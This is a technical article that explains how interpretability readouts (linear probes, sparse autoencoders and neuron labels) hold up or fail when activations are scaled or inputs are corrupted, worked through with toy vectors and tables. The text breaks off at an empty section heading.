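# Robustness of interpretability feature readouts to input corruption and activation scaling

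## What is a feature readout, and what could disturb it?

A feature readout is a procedure that turns the internal activity of a neural network into a statement about what the network represents. A neural network passes an image or a text through a sequence of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers whose meaning is unknown at first. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, use readouts to interpret these numbers. For example, a small classifier fitted to the numbers inside a language model might mark a request as malicious. Another procedure might label one neuron in an image classifier "bus".

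Feature readouts are useful only if they stay stable when nothing relevant has changed. Scaling all the activations by the same factor can disturb them, and so can noise, misspellings or rewording in the input.

### Activation vectors and feature directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Real activation vectors are long, but a two-entry vector, A = (3, 4), is enough to show the geometry. The norm, or magnitude, of A is its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing A by its norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). Halving A gives (1.5, 2), which has norm 2.5 and the same direction.

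A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a linear representation. Only the map from features to activation vectors has to be linear; the features may depend on the input in very complicated ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a feature to have a causal influence on the network's behaviour. A readout alone can't establish this influence because it only detects the feature.

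We measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the direction for "malicious request" is u = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The projection of A is then 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Dividing that by A's norm, 5, gives 0.96, the cosine of the angle between A and u. The projection depends on both the norm and the direction of A, while the cosine depends only on the direction.

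One vector carries many features at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as lying "more or less far along thousands of directions". Networks may also represent more features than a layer has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. If they do, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a change in one feature also changes the projections onto others.

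The assumption that features are directions has limits. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that all features are directions from the claim that some are, and list counterexamples to the first. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Some recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time, encode a token's position in concentric shells, so the position depends on the distance from the origin, or norm. A readout that discarded the norm would miss that feature.

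### The residual stream and RMSNorm

Most of the language models that appear later are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A standard layer makes two additions, one from an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Ignoring normalisation, Barez and colleagues write the stream after any layer as the token's initial embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. The stream's norm therefore results from many additions.

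Many transformers normalise the stream before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced, divides each vector by its root-mean-square size:

yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

The γᵢ are learned scale factors, one per entry, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability (*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, 2026). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset (*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, 2025). For A = (3, 4), the root-mean-square size is √12.5, about 3.54. With every γᵢ equal to 1 and ε small enough to ignore, the output is about (0.85, 1.13). The halved vector (1.5, 2) gives the same output.

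The norm of the residual stream still matters in a transformer with RMSNorm, because the layer receives a normalised copy but adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Suppose the layer adds (0, 1) to both A = (3, 4) and the halved vector (1.5, 2). The results, (3, 5) and (1.5, 3), point in different directions.

### Three families of readout

A **linear probe** is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares linear probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. To build a probe, a researcher runs labeled inputs through the network, records the activation vector h for each input at a chosen layer, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b separates the inputs that have the property from those that lack it. This leaves the network unchanged. With w = u = (0.8,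 0.6) and b = −3, A scores 4.8 − 3 = 1.8, so a probe with its threshold at zero would output "malicious".

High probe accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses the property, because later layers may not use the information, or the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property.

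**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each learned unit, called a latent, has a direction and an activation value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, without specifying in advance what each latent should represent. In the version described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder subtracts a learned offset from the activation vector and computes one score per latent. A rule called TopK then keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction, sums the results and adds the offset back.

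A toy SAE with no offset has three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). For A = (3, 4), the encoder scores are 3, 4 and 4.8. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the third latent, and the decoder returns 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88), a rough approximation of A. The second latent is now inactive even though A has a component of 4 along its direction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that information can be present even when a latent is inactive, because several latents can share a concept, or a more specialised latent can take over a broader property.

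Other SAEs select latents differently. JumpReLU keeps every latent whose score exceeds that latent's learned threshold. BatchTopK sets a budget for a whole batch of inputs and keeps the largest scores in the batch. Suppose a batch contains A and a second vector, B = (3.5, 0), whose three scores are 3.5, 0 and 2.8. With an average budget of one latent per input, BatchTopK keeps the two largest scores, 4.8 and 4. Both come from A, so B has no active latents. To prevent an input's reading from depending on the other inputs in its batch, BatchTopK SAEs switch to one fixed threshold after training, as Barez and colleagues explain.

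Preprocessing matters as much as the rule for activating latents. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation vector's entries and rescale the result to norm 1 before encoding it, so differences in norm between tokens don't affect the latents' scores.

**Neuron labelling**, the third family, gives a lasting name to a unit of the network. The researcher runs a collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network, records where the unit responds strongly, and looks for the concept that best matches those places. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for image classifiers, choosing from a fixed list the concept that overlapped most with a neuron's strongest responses. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, which instead generates a free-form phrase describing the image regions that activate the neuron most.

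*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of how a neuron is labeled. The probing dataset has six images: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo. The neuron responds to the first three. The overlap score for a concept is the number of images that both excite the neuron and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so the neuron is labeled "pet". If "pet" had not been on the list of concepts, the label would have been "dog".

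The three families overlap in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues let a unit be any single number computed from the input, whether it comes from a neuron, a probe or an SAE latent. Researchers also often name latents much as they name neurons, from the texts that activate them most.

### Scores, verdicts and unit labels

A readout can output a score, a verdict or a unit label. A score is a number, such as the probe's 1.8 for A. A verdict is a decision about one input, such as "malicious" or "the third latent is active". A unit label, such as "pet", is a claim about how a neuron or latent behaves over many inputs. Calling a readout robust means little without specifying which of these outputs is being tested.

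A large change in score can leave the verdict unchanged. Doubling A raises the probe's score from 1.8 to 6.6, and the output is still "malicious". B is close to the threshold, with a score of 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, which counts as harmless, but an increase of 0.25 would change its verdict. The verdict also depends on where the operator sets the threshold. One might set it so that only 1% of harmless inputs raise an alarm, then measure the share of malicious inputs that the probe catches. A disturbance that shifts every score by the same amount would preserve their ranking but could still greatly reduce that share.

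Unit labels behave differently again, because a unit is labeled with the concept that best overlaps its responses. Losing one response changes the label only if another concept then overlaps better. For example, if noise stops the "pet" neuron from responding to one of the dog images, its label stays "pet", with an overlap of 0.67 against 0.5 for "cat". If the neuron instead stops responding to the cat image, its label changes to "dog", which now has an overlap of 1 against 0.67 for "pet".

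### Scaling and input corruption

Scaling multiplies activation vectors by a positive number, which changes their norms but not their directions. Global scaling uses the same number for all inputs, while per-input scaling uses different numbers for different inputs or tokens. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* similarly distinguishes rescaling a whole dataset from rescaling a single training case, and lists RMSNorm as unaffected by either. The toy vectors show that a readout can be robust to one kind of scaling but not the other.

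| Activation vector | Norm | Projection on u | Cosine with u | Probe score (projection − 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = (3, 4) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| B = (3.5, 0) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| A halved = (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.96 | −0.6 |
| B halved = (1.75, 0) | 1.75 | 1.4 | 0.80 | −1.6 |

If both vectors shrink by half, A still has the larger projection (2.4 against 1.4), but if only A shrinks by half, B has the larger one (2.8 against 2.4).

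A readout f is scale-invariant if multiplying the activation h by any positive c leaves the output unchanged, so f(c·h) = f(h). It is equivariant if the output is multiplied by the same factor, so f(c·h) = c·f(h). In the table, the cosine is invariant and the projection is equivariant. The probe score is neither, because its offset of −3 stays fixed while the projection changes. An equivariant score can still give an invariant verdict, for instance when the verdict depends only on whether the score is above zero. The exact conditions for invariance or equivariance depend on offsets, thresholds and preprocessing.

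Input corruption changes the input before the network processes it, but leaves the meaning intact for a human. Examples include pixel noise, typing errors and synonyms. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, add a small random number to each pixel value in the probing dataset and then run the labelling procedure as before. The altered input passes through all the layers up to the readout, and the resulting activation vector can differ from the clean one in norm, direction or both.

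Whether a change counts as corruption depends on the feature. Replacing "big" with "large" should not affect a feature for the topic of a sentence, but it should turn off a feature for the word "big". Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for tests whose controls preserve whatever should stay the same according to the claim about the feature.

### Did the network change, or only the reading?

When a reading changes, either the network has come to represent something different or the instrument has read the same thing differently. With scaling the answer can be plain. If a researcher records A, halves the recorded copy and hands that copy to the probe, the network has already finished its work, and the switch from "malicious" to "harmless" belongs entirely to the probe. (Putting the halved vector back into the network is another experiment, since later layers may then compute something else.)

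Corruption is harder to judge. Suppose a typing error turns A into (1.5, 2). The probe's score falls to −0.6 and its verdict flips, but the vector's direction is unchanged. Now suppose the error turns A into (4, −1). The score is −0.4 and the verdict also flips, but the cosine with u has dropped from 0.96 to about 0.63, so the representation has moved away from the feature. The verdict is the same in both cases and the scores are close, so the probe's output barely distinguishes them.

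*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) proposes separating the effects of a probe from those of the model by varying one while holding the other fixed. For a corrupted input, this could mean applying several readouts to the same activation vectors, or training a new probe on corrupted inputs to test whether the property is still decodable. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations still contained the information.

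Even in the first of the two cases, where only the norm shrank, geometry alone doesn't establish that the probe was wrong. Calling its flipped classification an error assumes that the network doesn't use the norm to carry information. If the network uses a shorter vector to represent a weaker or less certain feature, the lower score was correct.

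## Which readouts stay the same when activations are multiplied by a constant?

A readout's formula determines how it responds to a change in the norm of the activations, but only experiments can show whether the network uses that norm. In the derivations below, x is an activation vector and α is a positive number that multiplies it.

### Projections, probes and cosines

The projection of x onto a direction w is the inner product w·x, and w·(αx) = α(w·x). Because α is positive, a readout that depends only on the projection's sign is the same at every scale. Multiplying all inputs by the same α also preserves their ranking by projection, but using a different α for each input can change the ranking, as the toy vectors A and B showed.

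A probe adds an offset b, so its score on the scaled vector is α(w·x) + b. The verdict flips where this score crosses zero, at

α = −b / (w·x),

if that value is positive. With w·x = 3 and b = −2, the unscaled score is 1 and the verdict flips at α = 2/3. If w·x and b have the same sign, no positive α flips the verdict.

Scaling moves x along a line through the origin. A probe's decision boundary passes through the origin only when b is zero, so with any other offset, scaling can move x across the boundary. As α shrinks towards zero, every score approaches b, so a probe with a negative offset eventually classifies every input as harmless. As α grows, the offset becomes negligible and the classification depends only on the sign of w·x. The malicious-request probe has an offset of −3. A has a projection of 4.8, so its classification flips to "harmless" once α falls below 0.625. B has a projection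 of 2.8, so its classification flips to "malicious" once α exceeds about 1.07, a 7% increase in norm.

Many probes convert the score into a probability with the logistic function. This probability depends on scale even when the offset is zero. For example, doubling the activations would raise a score of 1 to 2, and the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The classification stays the same if the cut-off is 0.5, but changes if the cut-off is 0.8, because that cut-off acts like an offset.

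Retraining a probe can hide the effect of global scaling. When activations are halved, a probe with weights 2w and the original offset gives exactly the original scores. High accuracy from a retrained probe therefore doesn't show how accurate the original probe would be on the scaled activations.

The cosine between x and w is invariant under both global and per-input scaling for any nonzero x, because α cancels separately for each vector.

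Cosine similarity is no longer invariant to scaling if a fixed mean is subtracted from the activations first. Take x = (4, 1), a mean μ = (2, 0) and a feature direction w = (1, 0). The centred vector is (2, 1), and its cosine with w is 0.894. Halving x gives (2, 0.5), which becomes (0, 0.5) after centring, and the cosine drops to 0. Scaling x to a quarter of its original size gives a cosine of −0.97. When x is scaled by α, the centred vector αx − μ is generally not a multiple of x − μ, so its direction changes.

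Recomputing the mean on the scaled dataset fixes this for global scaling. If every activation halves, the mean becomes (1, 0), the centred vector is (1, 0.5), and the cosine is 0.894 again. Recomputing generally doesn't restore the cosine under per-input scaling, because no single factor relates the old mean to the new one. In the cosine-scored autoencoders that *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) proposes, the encoder also subtracts a learned offset before computing the cosine, so that offset must scale with the activations for the cosine to stay the same.

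### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE encoder is essentially a bank of probes with a rule for which ones stay active. It can contain two kinds of offset: a centring offset p, which it subtracts from x, and an encoder offset bᵢ for each latent. Latent i then has the score

wᵢ·(x − p) + bᵢ = wᵢ·x + cᵢ, where cᵢ = bᵢ − wᵢ·p.

The combined offset cᵢ does not depend on x. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, uses this identity after training to fold the centring offset into the encoder. So an encoder with no visible centring step can still have one built into its offsets.

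After scaling, the score is α(wᵢ·x) + cᵢ. The simplest activation rule, ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero, so the latent stays on or off at every scale only if cᵢ is zero or has the same sign as wᵢ·x. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rewrites the offset as a threshold on the projection. For a latent with unit direction v, weight magnitude m and offset b, the threshold is t = −b/m, and the activation above it is m(x·v − t). If m = 2 and b = −2, then t = 1, and a vector with projection 1.6 gives an activation of 1.2. Halving the vector lowers the projection to 0.8, which turns the latent off. Doubling it keeps the latent on but raises the activation to 4.4, more than three times the original, because the offset does not scale with the vector.

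JumpReLU leaves scores above a latent's threshold θᵢ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With no offsets, a latent with score 4.8 and threshold 3 stays on only while α exceeds 0.625, and above that point its activation is proportional to α. More generally, the latent switches on or off at α = (θᵢ − cᵢ)/(wᵢ·x) if that value is positive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that scores are often low but still positive when a feature is absent, and that the threshold removes these false positives. Scaling the activations up can bring the false positives back by pushing those scores over the threshold.

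TopK compares the latents' scores with each other, not with a fixed threshold. If every offset cᵢ is zero, α multiplies all the scores for a token equally, so the selection stays the same under both global and per-input scaling. A single non-zero offset can make the selection depend on scale. The toy SAE with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) gave A the scores 3, 4 and 4.8, so the third latent scored highest. With an encoder offset of −0.5, the third latent's score falls to 4.3, which is still the highest. Halving A changes the scores to 1.5, 2 and 1.9, so the second latent now scores highest.

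A centring offset alone can have the same effect. Subtracting (0.6, 0) from A gives scores of 2.4, 4 and 4.32. Subtracting it from the halved vector gives 0.9, 2 and 1.92, so the selection again moves from the third latent to the second. Scaling preserves the ranking of the latents whenever all the cᵢ are equal, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order. If the cᵢ differ, a sufficiently short vector activates the latents with the largest offsets, regardless of its direction.

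Published TopK encoders generally have offsets. Gao and colleagues include a centring offset but no encoder offset. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) write TopK with an encoder offset in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses both. None of these formulas guarantees, without further preprocessing, that the same features are selected when activations are multiplied by a constant.

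Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK makes the same selection under global scaling if every cᵢ is zero, but not under per-input scaling. When a latent's weight vector has length 1, its score for a token is the token's norm times the cosine between the token and the latent's direction. A token with norm 10 and cosine 0.3 therefore scores 3.0, while a token with norm 4 and cosine 0.7 scores 2.8 despite being much better aligned with the latent. Naihin and Stambler warn that this can give high-norm tokens a disproportionate share of the activations selected in a batch.

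Scaling one input can change the readout of another. In the earlier batch of A and B, with a budget of two latents, A took both places. Halving only A's activation vector lowers its scores to 1.5, 2 and 2.4, while B's stay at 3.5, 0 and 2.8. B then takes both places, although its activation vector has not changed.

After training, BatchTopK SAEs use a fixed threshold, which removes this dependence on the batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate it by taking the smallest positive activation in each batch and averaging over batches. With a fixed threshold, however, global scaling can also change which tokens activate a latent. If the threshold is 2.9, the token scoring 3.0 activates the latent and the token scoring 2.8 does not. Halving both scores leaves the latent off for both tokens, and doubling them turns it on for both. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose encoder also has both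 offsets, describes the thresholded form as equivalent to selection over the batch, but this can hold only near the scale of the training activations.

The number of active latents also depends on scale. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and they argue that this is because tokens contain different amounts of information. Norm could also contribute, because without offsets, doubling a token's activation vector activates every latent whose score was more than half the threshold. Counting active latents isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

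Quadratic latents respond more steeply to scaling than linear ones. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), each latent has a matrix W instead of a direction, and its activation is xᵀWx. Multiplying x by α multiplies this activation by α², so halving the vector quarters the activation. If a linear latent and a quadratic latent both have activations at twice a fixed threshold, the linear one switches off when the norm of x falls to 50% of its original value, while the quadratic one switches off at about 71%.

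### Normalising the activations first

Preprocessing, such as the mean subtraction and rescaling that Gao and colleagues use, can remove scale before any offset or threshold is applied. The vector x = (4, 1) has a mean entry of 2.5, so centring gives (1.5, −1.5). The halved vector (2, 0.5) has a mean entry of 1.25, so centring gives (0.75, −0.75). Because the mean is taken within each vector, halving the vector also halves the centred result, and rescaling then makes the two identical. The full procedure of Gao and colleagues is therefore invariant under both kinds of scaling, even though its encoder has a centring offset.

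Lieberum and colleagues divide all activation vectors at a site by one fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared norm of the resulting vectors is 1. This lets them reuse training settings across layers and sites, where raw norms vary by orders of magnitude. It leaves the relative norms of tokens unchanged, so it does not cancel scaling applied to individual inputs.

After training, Lieberum and colleagues rescale the SAE's parameters so that it accepts raw activations. Multiplying the offsets and thresholds by the normalisation constant s, while keeping the encoder and decoder weights, would achieve this. Users then don't need to normalise activations, but the thresholds are still set for activations of the original size. Re-estimating s on scaled activations and adjusting the parameters to match would restore invariance under global scaling.

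Standardisation subtracts each entry's mean over a dataset and divides by its standard deviation. Whether this cancels a change of scale also depends on when the researcher computes those statistics. Suppose one entry takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so 6 becomes 1.22. If all three values halve and the researcher keeps the original statistics, the third input gets (3 − 4)/1.63 = −0.61. If the researcher recomputes them, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the third input gets 1.22 again.

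Refitting does not preserve scores when the scaling differs between inputs. If only the third value halves, the dataset becomes 2, 4 and 3, and the refitted score of the second input rises from 0 to 1.22 although its activation is unchanged. Refitting also requires a dataset, which a monitor that reads one request at a time may not have. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) instead keeps the statistics fixed by folding the mean and standard deviation of an initial set of activations into the SAE's weights after training.

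### Neuron labels, correlations and AUC

Neuron labelling, as Srivastava and colleagues describe it, sets each neuron's threshold at a quantile of its activations over the probing dataset. For *Network Dissection*, this threshold marks the top 0.5% of activations. Multiplying all the activations by α also multiplies the threshold by α, so the same image regions exceed it and the neuron keeps its label. MILAN's phrase for a neuron also stays the same, because it depends on which images and regions activate the neuron most, and global scaling doesn't change these.

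Scaling each input's activations by a different constant can completely change a neuron's label. Suppose the probing dataset has two images of buses and two of beds, and the threshold marks the top half of the neuron's responses. The table also shows how well the responses track the concept "bus".

| | Original | All responses halved | Only bus responses halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
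| Bus 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bed 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Bed 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Threshold | 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Label | bus | bus | bed |
| Pearson correlation with "bus" | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.89 |
| AUC for "bus" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even global scaling can change a label that depends on a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 6, the original responses give the label "bus", but halving them all leaves no image above the threshold, so the neuron has no label.

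The Pearson correlation divides the covariance between the responses and the concept by both standard deviations. A common factor α appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Adding a constant to every response doesn't change the correlation either. When only the responses to the bus images shrink, there is no common factor to cancel, and in this example the correlation reverses sign.

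AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. It depends only on the ranking of the scores. For a probe with score w·x + b, global scaling preserves the AUC for any offset b, because b shifts every score equally.

A detector can therefore fail while its AUC stays the same. If A is malicious and B is harmless, the malicious-request probe has an AUC of 1 on this pair. After both scores halve, the AUC is still 1, but the probe classifies both inputs as harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) also stays the same if the operator resets the threshold on the scaled data, but both rates can change if the operator keeps the old threshold.

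Dooms and colleagues use another statistic that stays the same when all activations are multiplied by the same constant. Their Hoyer density measures how evenly a latent's activations are spread across inputs, using the ratio of their summed absolute values to the Euclidean length of the activation vector. The activations (3, 4, 0, 0) have a ratio of 7/5, which becomes a density of 0.4 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Doubling all four activations leaves the density at 0.4, but doubling only the second lowers it to 0.29. They also subtract a learned offset from the activations, so the density stays the same only if the offset is multiplied by the same constant.

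### The ReLU rescaling symmetry

A common factor matters even if nobody tampers with the activations, because a network's function does not fully determine their size. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Multiplying the unit's incoming weights u and bias b by α therefore multiplies its activation by α on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights v by α cancels the change:

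(v/α) · ReLU(α(u·h + b)) = v · ReLU(u·h + b),

where h is the vector of activations entering the unit. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves the symmetry for fully connected networks in this way.

A unit with incoming weights (1, 2), bias −1 and one outgoing weight of 3 has an activation of 3 on the input (2, 1) and passes 9 to the next layer. Rescaling the unit by α = 10 changes the incoming weights to (10, 20), the bias to −10 and the outgoing weight to 0.3. The activation becomes 30, but the unit still passes on 9. The bias has to scale too, as the definition in *Path-conditioned training* (2026) specifies. If it stayed at −1, the activation would be 39 and the next layer would receive 11.7.

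*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) combines these rescalings, with a separate positive factor for each hidden unit, into a family of parameter settings that compute the same function. Experiments on the network's inputs and outputs therefore can't determine whether a unit's proper activation is 3 or 30. However, each unit has one factor for all inputs, so the ratio between its responses to two inputs stays fixed, and an inactive unit remains inactive.

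Each ReLU unit's activations can be multiplied by a separate positive constant without changing the function the network computes, provided the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. Quantile-based labels, Pearson correlations and AUC for a single neuron stay the same, because all of that neuron's activations are multiplied by the same constant. A ranking of different neurons by activation size can change, and so can a cosine, which is only guaranteed to stay the same when the whole vector is multiplied by one positive constant. For example, if the entries of A = (3, 4) are the activations of two ReLU units, multiplying the first by 10 gives (30, 4), and the cosine with u = (0.8, 0.6) falls from 0.96 to 0.87. A probe's output stays the same if the researcher divides each of its weights by the corresponding unit's constant.

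*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the symmetry for feedforward ReLU networks without normalisation layers. An RMSNorm between the two layers would break it. For example, multiplying the first activation in (3, 4) by 10 raises the root-mean-square size from 3.5 to 21.4, which shrinks the normalised second activation from 1.13 to 0.19. Dividing the first unit's outgoing weights by 10 doesn't restore the second activation's normalised value.

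Parameter settings that compute the same function can also train differently. The same paper shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming weights change direction compared with its outgoing weights. Activation sizes in a trained network therefore depend on the training process as well as the function the network computes.

The weights of some networks without ReLU can also be rescaled without changing the output. A gated linear unit, which Dooms and colleagues write as C(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx), applies an activation function σ to Lx, multiplies the result entry by entry with Rx, and then applies C. Multiplying a row of R by α and dividing the matching column of C by α leaves the output unchanged for any σ.

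The residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm has a weaker version of this freedom, provided that every layer and the final output read the stream through an RMSNorm. Multiplying the initial embeddings and every layer's additions by the same α scales the whole stream, but each RMSNorm removes the factor if ε is small enough to ignore. The overall scale of such a stream is therefore arbitrary. In the earlier example, adding (0, 1) to the halved A gave a vector that pointed in a different direction from (3, 5). If the addition is halved too, the result is (1.5, 2.5), which is half of (3, 5) and points in the same direction. This argument applies to a global factor and does not cover differences in norm between tokens.

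### The scale of a sparse autoencoder's latents

An SAE also sets an arbitrary scale for its latents' activation values. Multiplying a latent's value by c and dividing its decoder direction by c leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that equal values in two SAEs therefore need not represent equal changes to the activation vector.

The ambiguity also affects training. Early ReLU SAEs encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activation values. *Aligned Training* (2026) notes that multiplying the encoder by a small positive scalar and dividing the decoder by the same scalar can make this penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe two remedies. The first fixes the scale by constraining every decoder direction to length 1. The second lets the lengths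 vary but multiplies each activation value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

Released SAEs do not always have decoder directions of length 1. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports lengths between 0.45 and 0.74 for ReLU SAEs that the benchmark SAEBench provides for the language model Pythia-160m. An activation of 1 in these SAEs therefore adds a vector with a length between 0.45 and 0.74 to the reconstruction. Multiplying each activation by its latent's decoder length makes the values comparable. Researchers can also build this correction into the SAE by multiplying each latent's encoder weights and offset by its decoder length, then rescaling the decoder direction to length 1.

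For ReLU, this conversion is exact and doesn't change which latents are active. For JumpReLU, each latent's threshold must also be multiplied by the same length. With TopK, latents can't be rescaled individually without risking a change in which ones are selected, because TopK compares their scores. In the toy SAE, multiplying the second latent's encoder weights by 1.5 raises its score on A from 4 to 6, above the third latent's 4.8. Dividing its decoder direction by 1.5 preserves its contribution when it is active, but TopK now selects the wrong latent. To keep TopK and BatchTopK selections unchanged, all latents must be scaled by the same factor.

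### Conditions for each readout

In the table, a readout "can change" if some scaling alters its output for some inputs. The offset cᵢ combines the centring and the encoder offset. Unless a row mentions preprocessing, the readout receives raw activations.

| Readout | Global scaling | Per-input scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection w·x, as a score | Scales with α; ranking of inputs stays | Scales with each input's α; ranking can change |
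| Projection above zero, as a verdict | Invariant | Invariant |
| Probe verdict, w·x + b > 0 | Invariant if b = 0; otherwise flips at α = −b/(w·x) if positive | Same condition for each input |
| Cosine without centring | Invariant for non-zero x | Invariant for non-zero x |
| Cosine after subtracting a non-zero mean | Can change with a fixed mean; invariant with a recomputed mean | Can change with either |
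| ReLU latent, on or off | Invariant if cᵢ = 0; otherwise flips at α = −cᵢ/(wᵢ·x) if positive | Same condition for each input |
| JumpReLU latent, on or off | Flips at α = (θᵢ − cᵢ)/(wᵢ·x) if positive | Same condition for each input |
| TopK selection | Invariant if every cᵢ = 0, or after rescaling each input to norm 1 before any fixed offset | Same conditions |
| BatchTopK selection during training | Invariant if every cᵢ = 0 | Can change, even for unscaled inputs in the batch |
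| BatchTopK with a fixed threshold | Same condition as JumpReLU | Same condition as JumpReLU |
| Quadratic latent xᵀWx, as a score | Scales with α²; ranking of inputs stays | Scales with each input's α²; ranking can change |
| Neuron label from a quantile threshold | Invariant if the threshold comes from the scaled data | Can change |
| Pearson correlation or AUC of w·x + b with a concept | Invariant for fixed w and b | Can change |
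| Standardised activation, frozen statistics | Can change | Can change |
| Standardised activation, refitted statistics | Invariant | Can change, even for unscaled inputs |

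## Does a language model use the magnitude of its activations, and should a readout?

The main argument for ignoring magnitude is that RMSNorm removes the norm from the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads. A probe or SAE usually reads the stream before this step, when the norm is still present. Naihin and Stambler conclude that an ordinary SAE measures a quantity the network discards.

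They are right about any single layer, but the conclusion doesn't extend to the whole network, because the norm of the residual stream also determines how much later layers can change its direction.

### Scaling the residual stream midway

A layer of a standard transformer replaces the stream h with

h + F(Norm(h)),

where F is the attention module or MLP and Norm is the normalisation in front of it. If a researcher doubles h partway through the network, Norm(h) stays the same, and so does the update F(Norm(h)). An update of norm 2 is 20% of a stream of norm 10, but only 10% of the doubled stream. If the update is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the original by about 11 degrees and the doubled one by about 6. The next layer therefore receives a different direction. Each layer's reading is scale-invariant, but the network as a whole is not.

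If a researcher multiplies the residual stream by a very large factor, the later updates become negligible and the output depends only on the stream's direction at that point. The later updates outweigh everything the earlier layers added when the factor is very small. The effect also depends on where the factor is applied. The final normalisation removes a factor applied after the last layer, whereas a factor applied early changes the relative weight of every update that follows.

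A version of this effect also occurs in trained networks. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that the stream's norm grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models the layers' outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. Under this assumption, the stream has a norm of about √L after L layers, so after 16 layers a new update needs a norm of about 4 to overwrite what is there. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages updates of that size and leaves late layers with little influence.

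*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the derivative of the normalisation contains a factor of one over the vector's root-mean-square size, so a fixed change to a longer vector alters the next layer's input less.

### Swapping directions and norms between tokens

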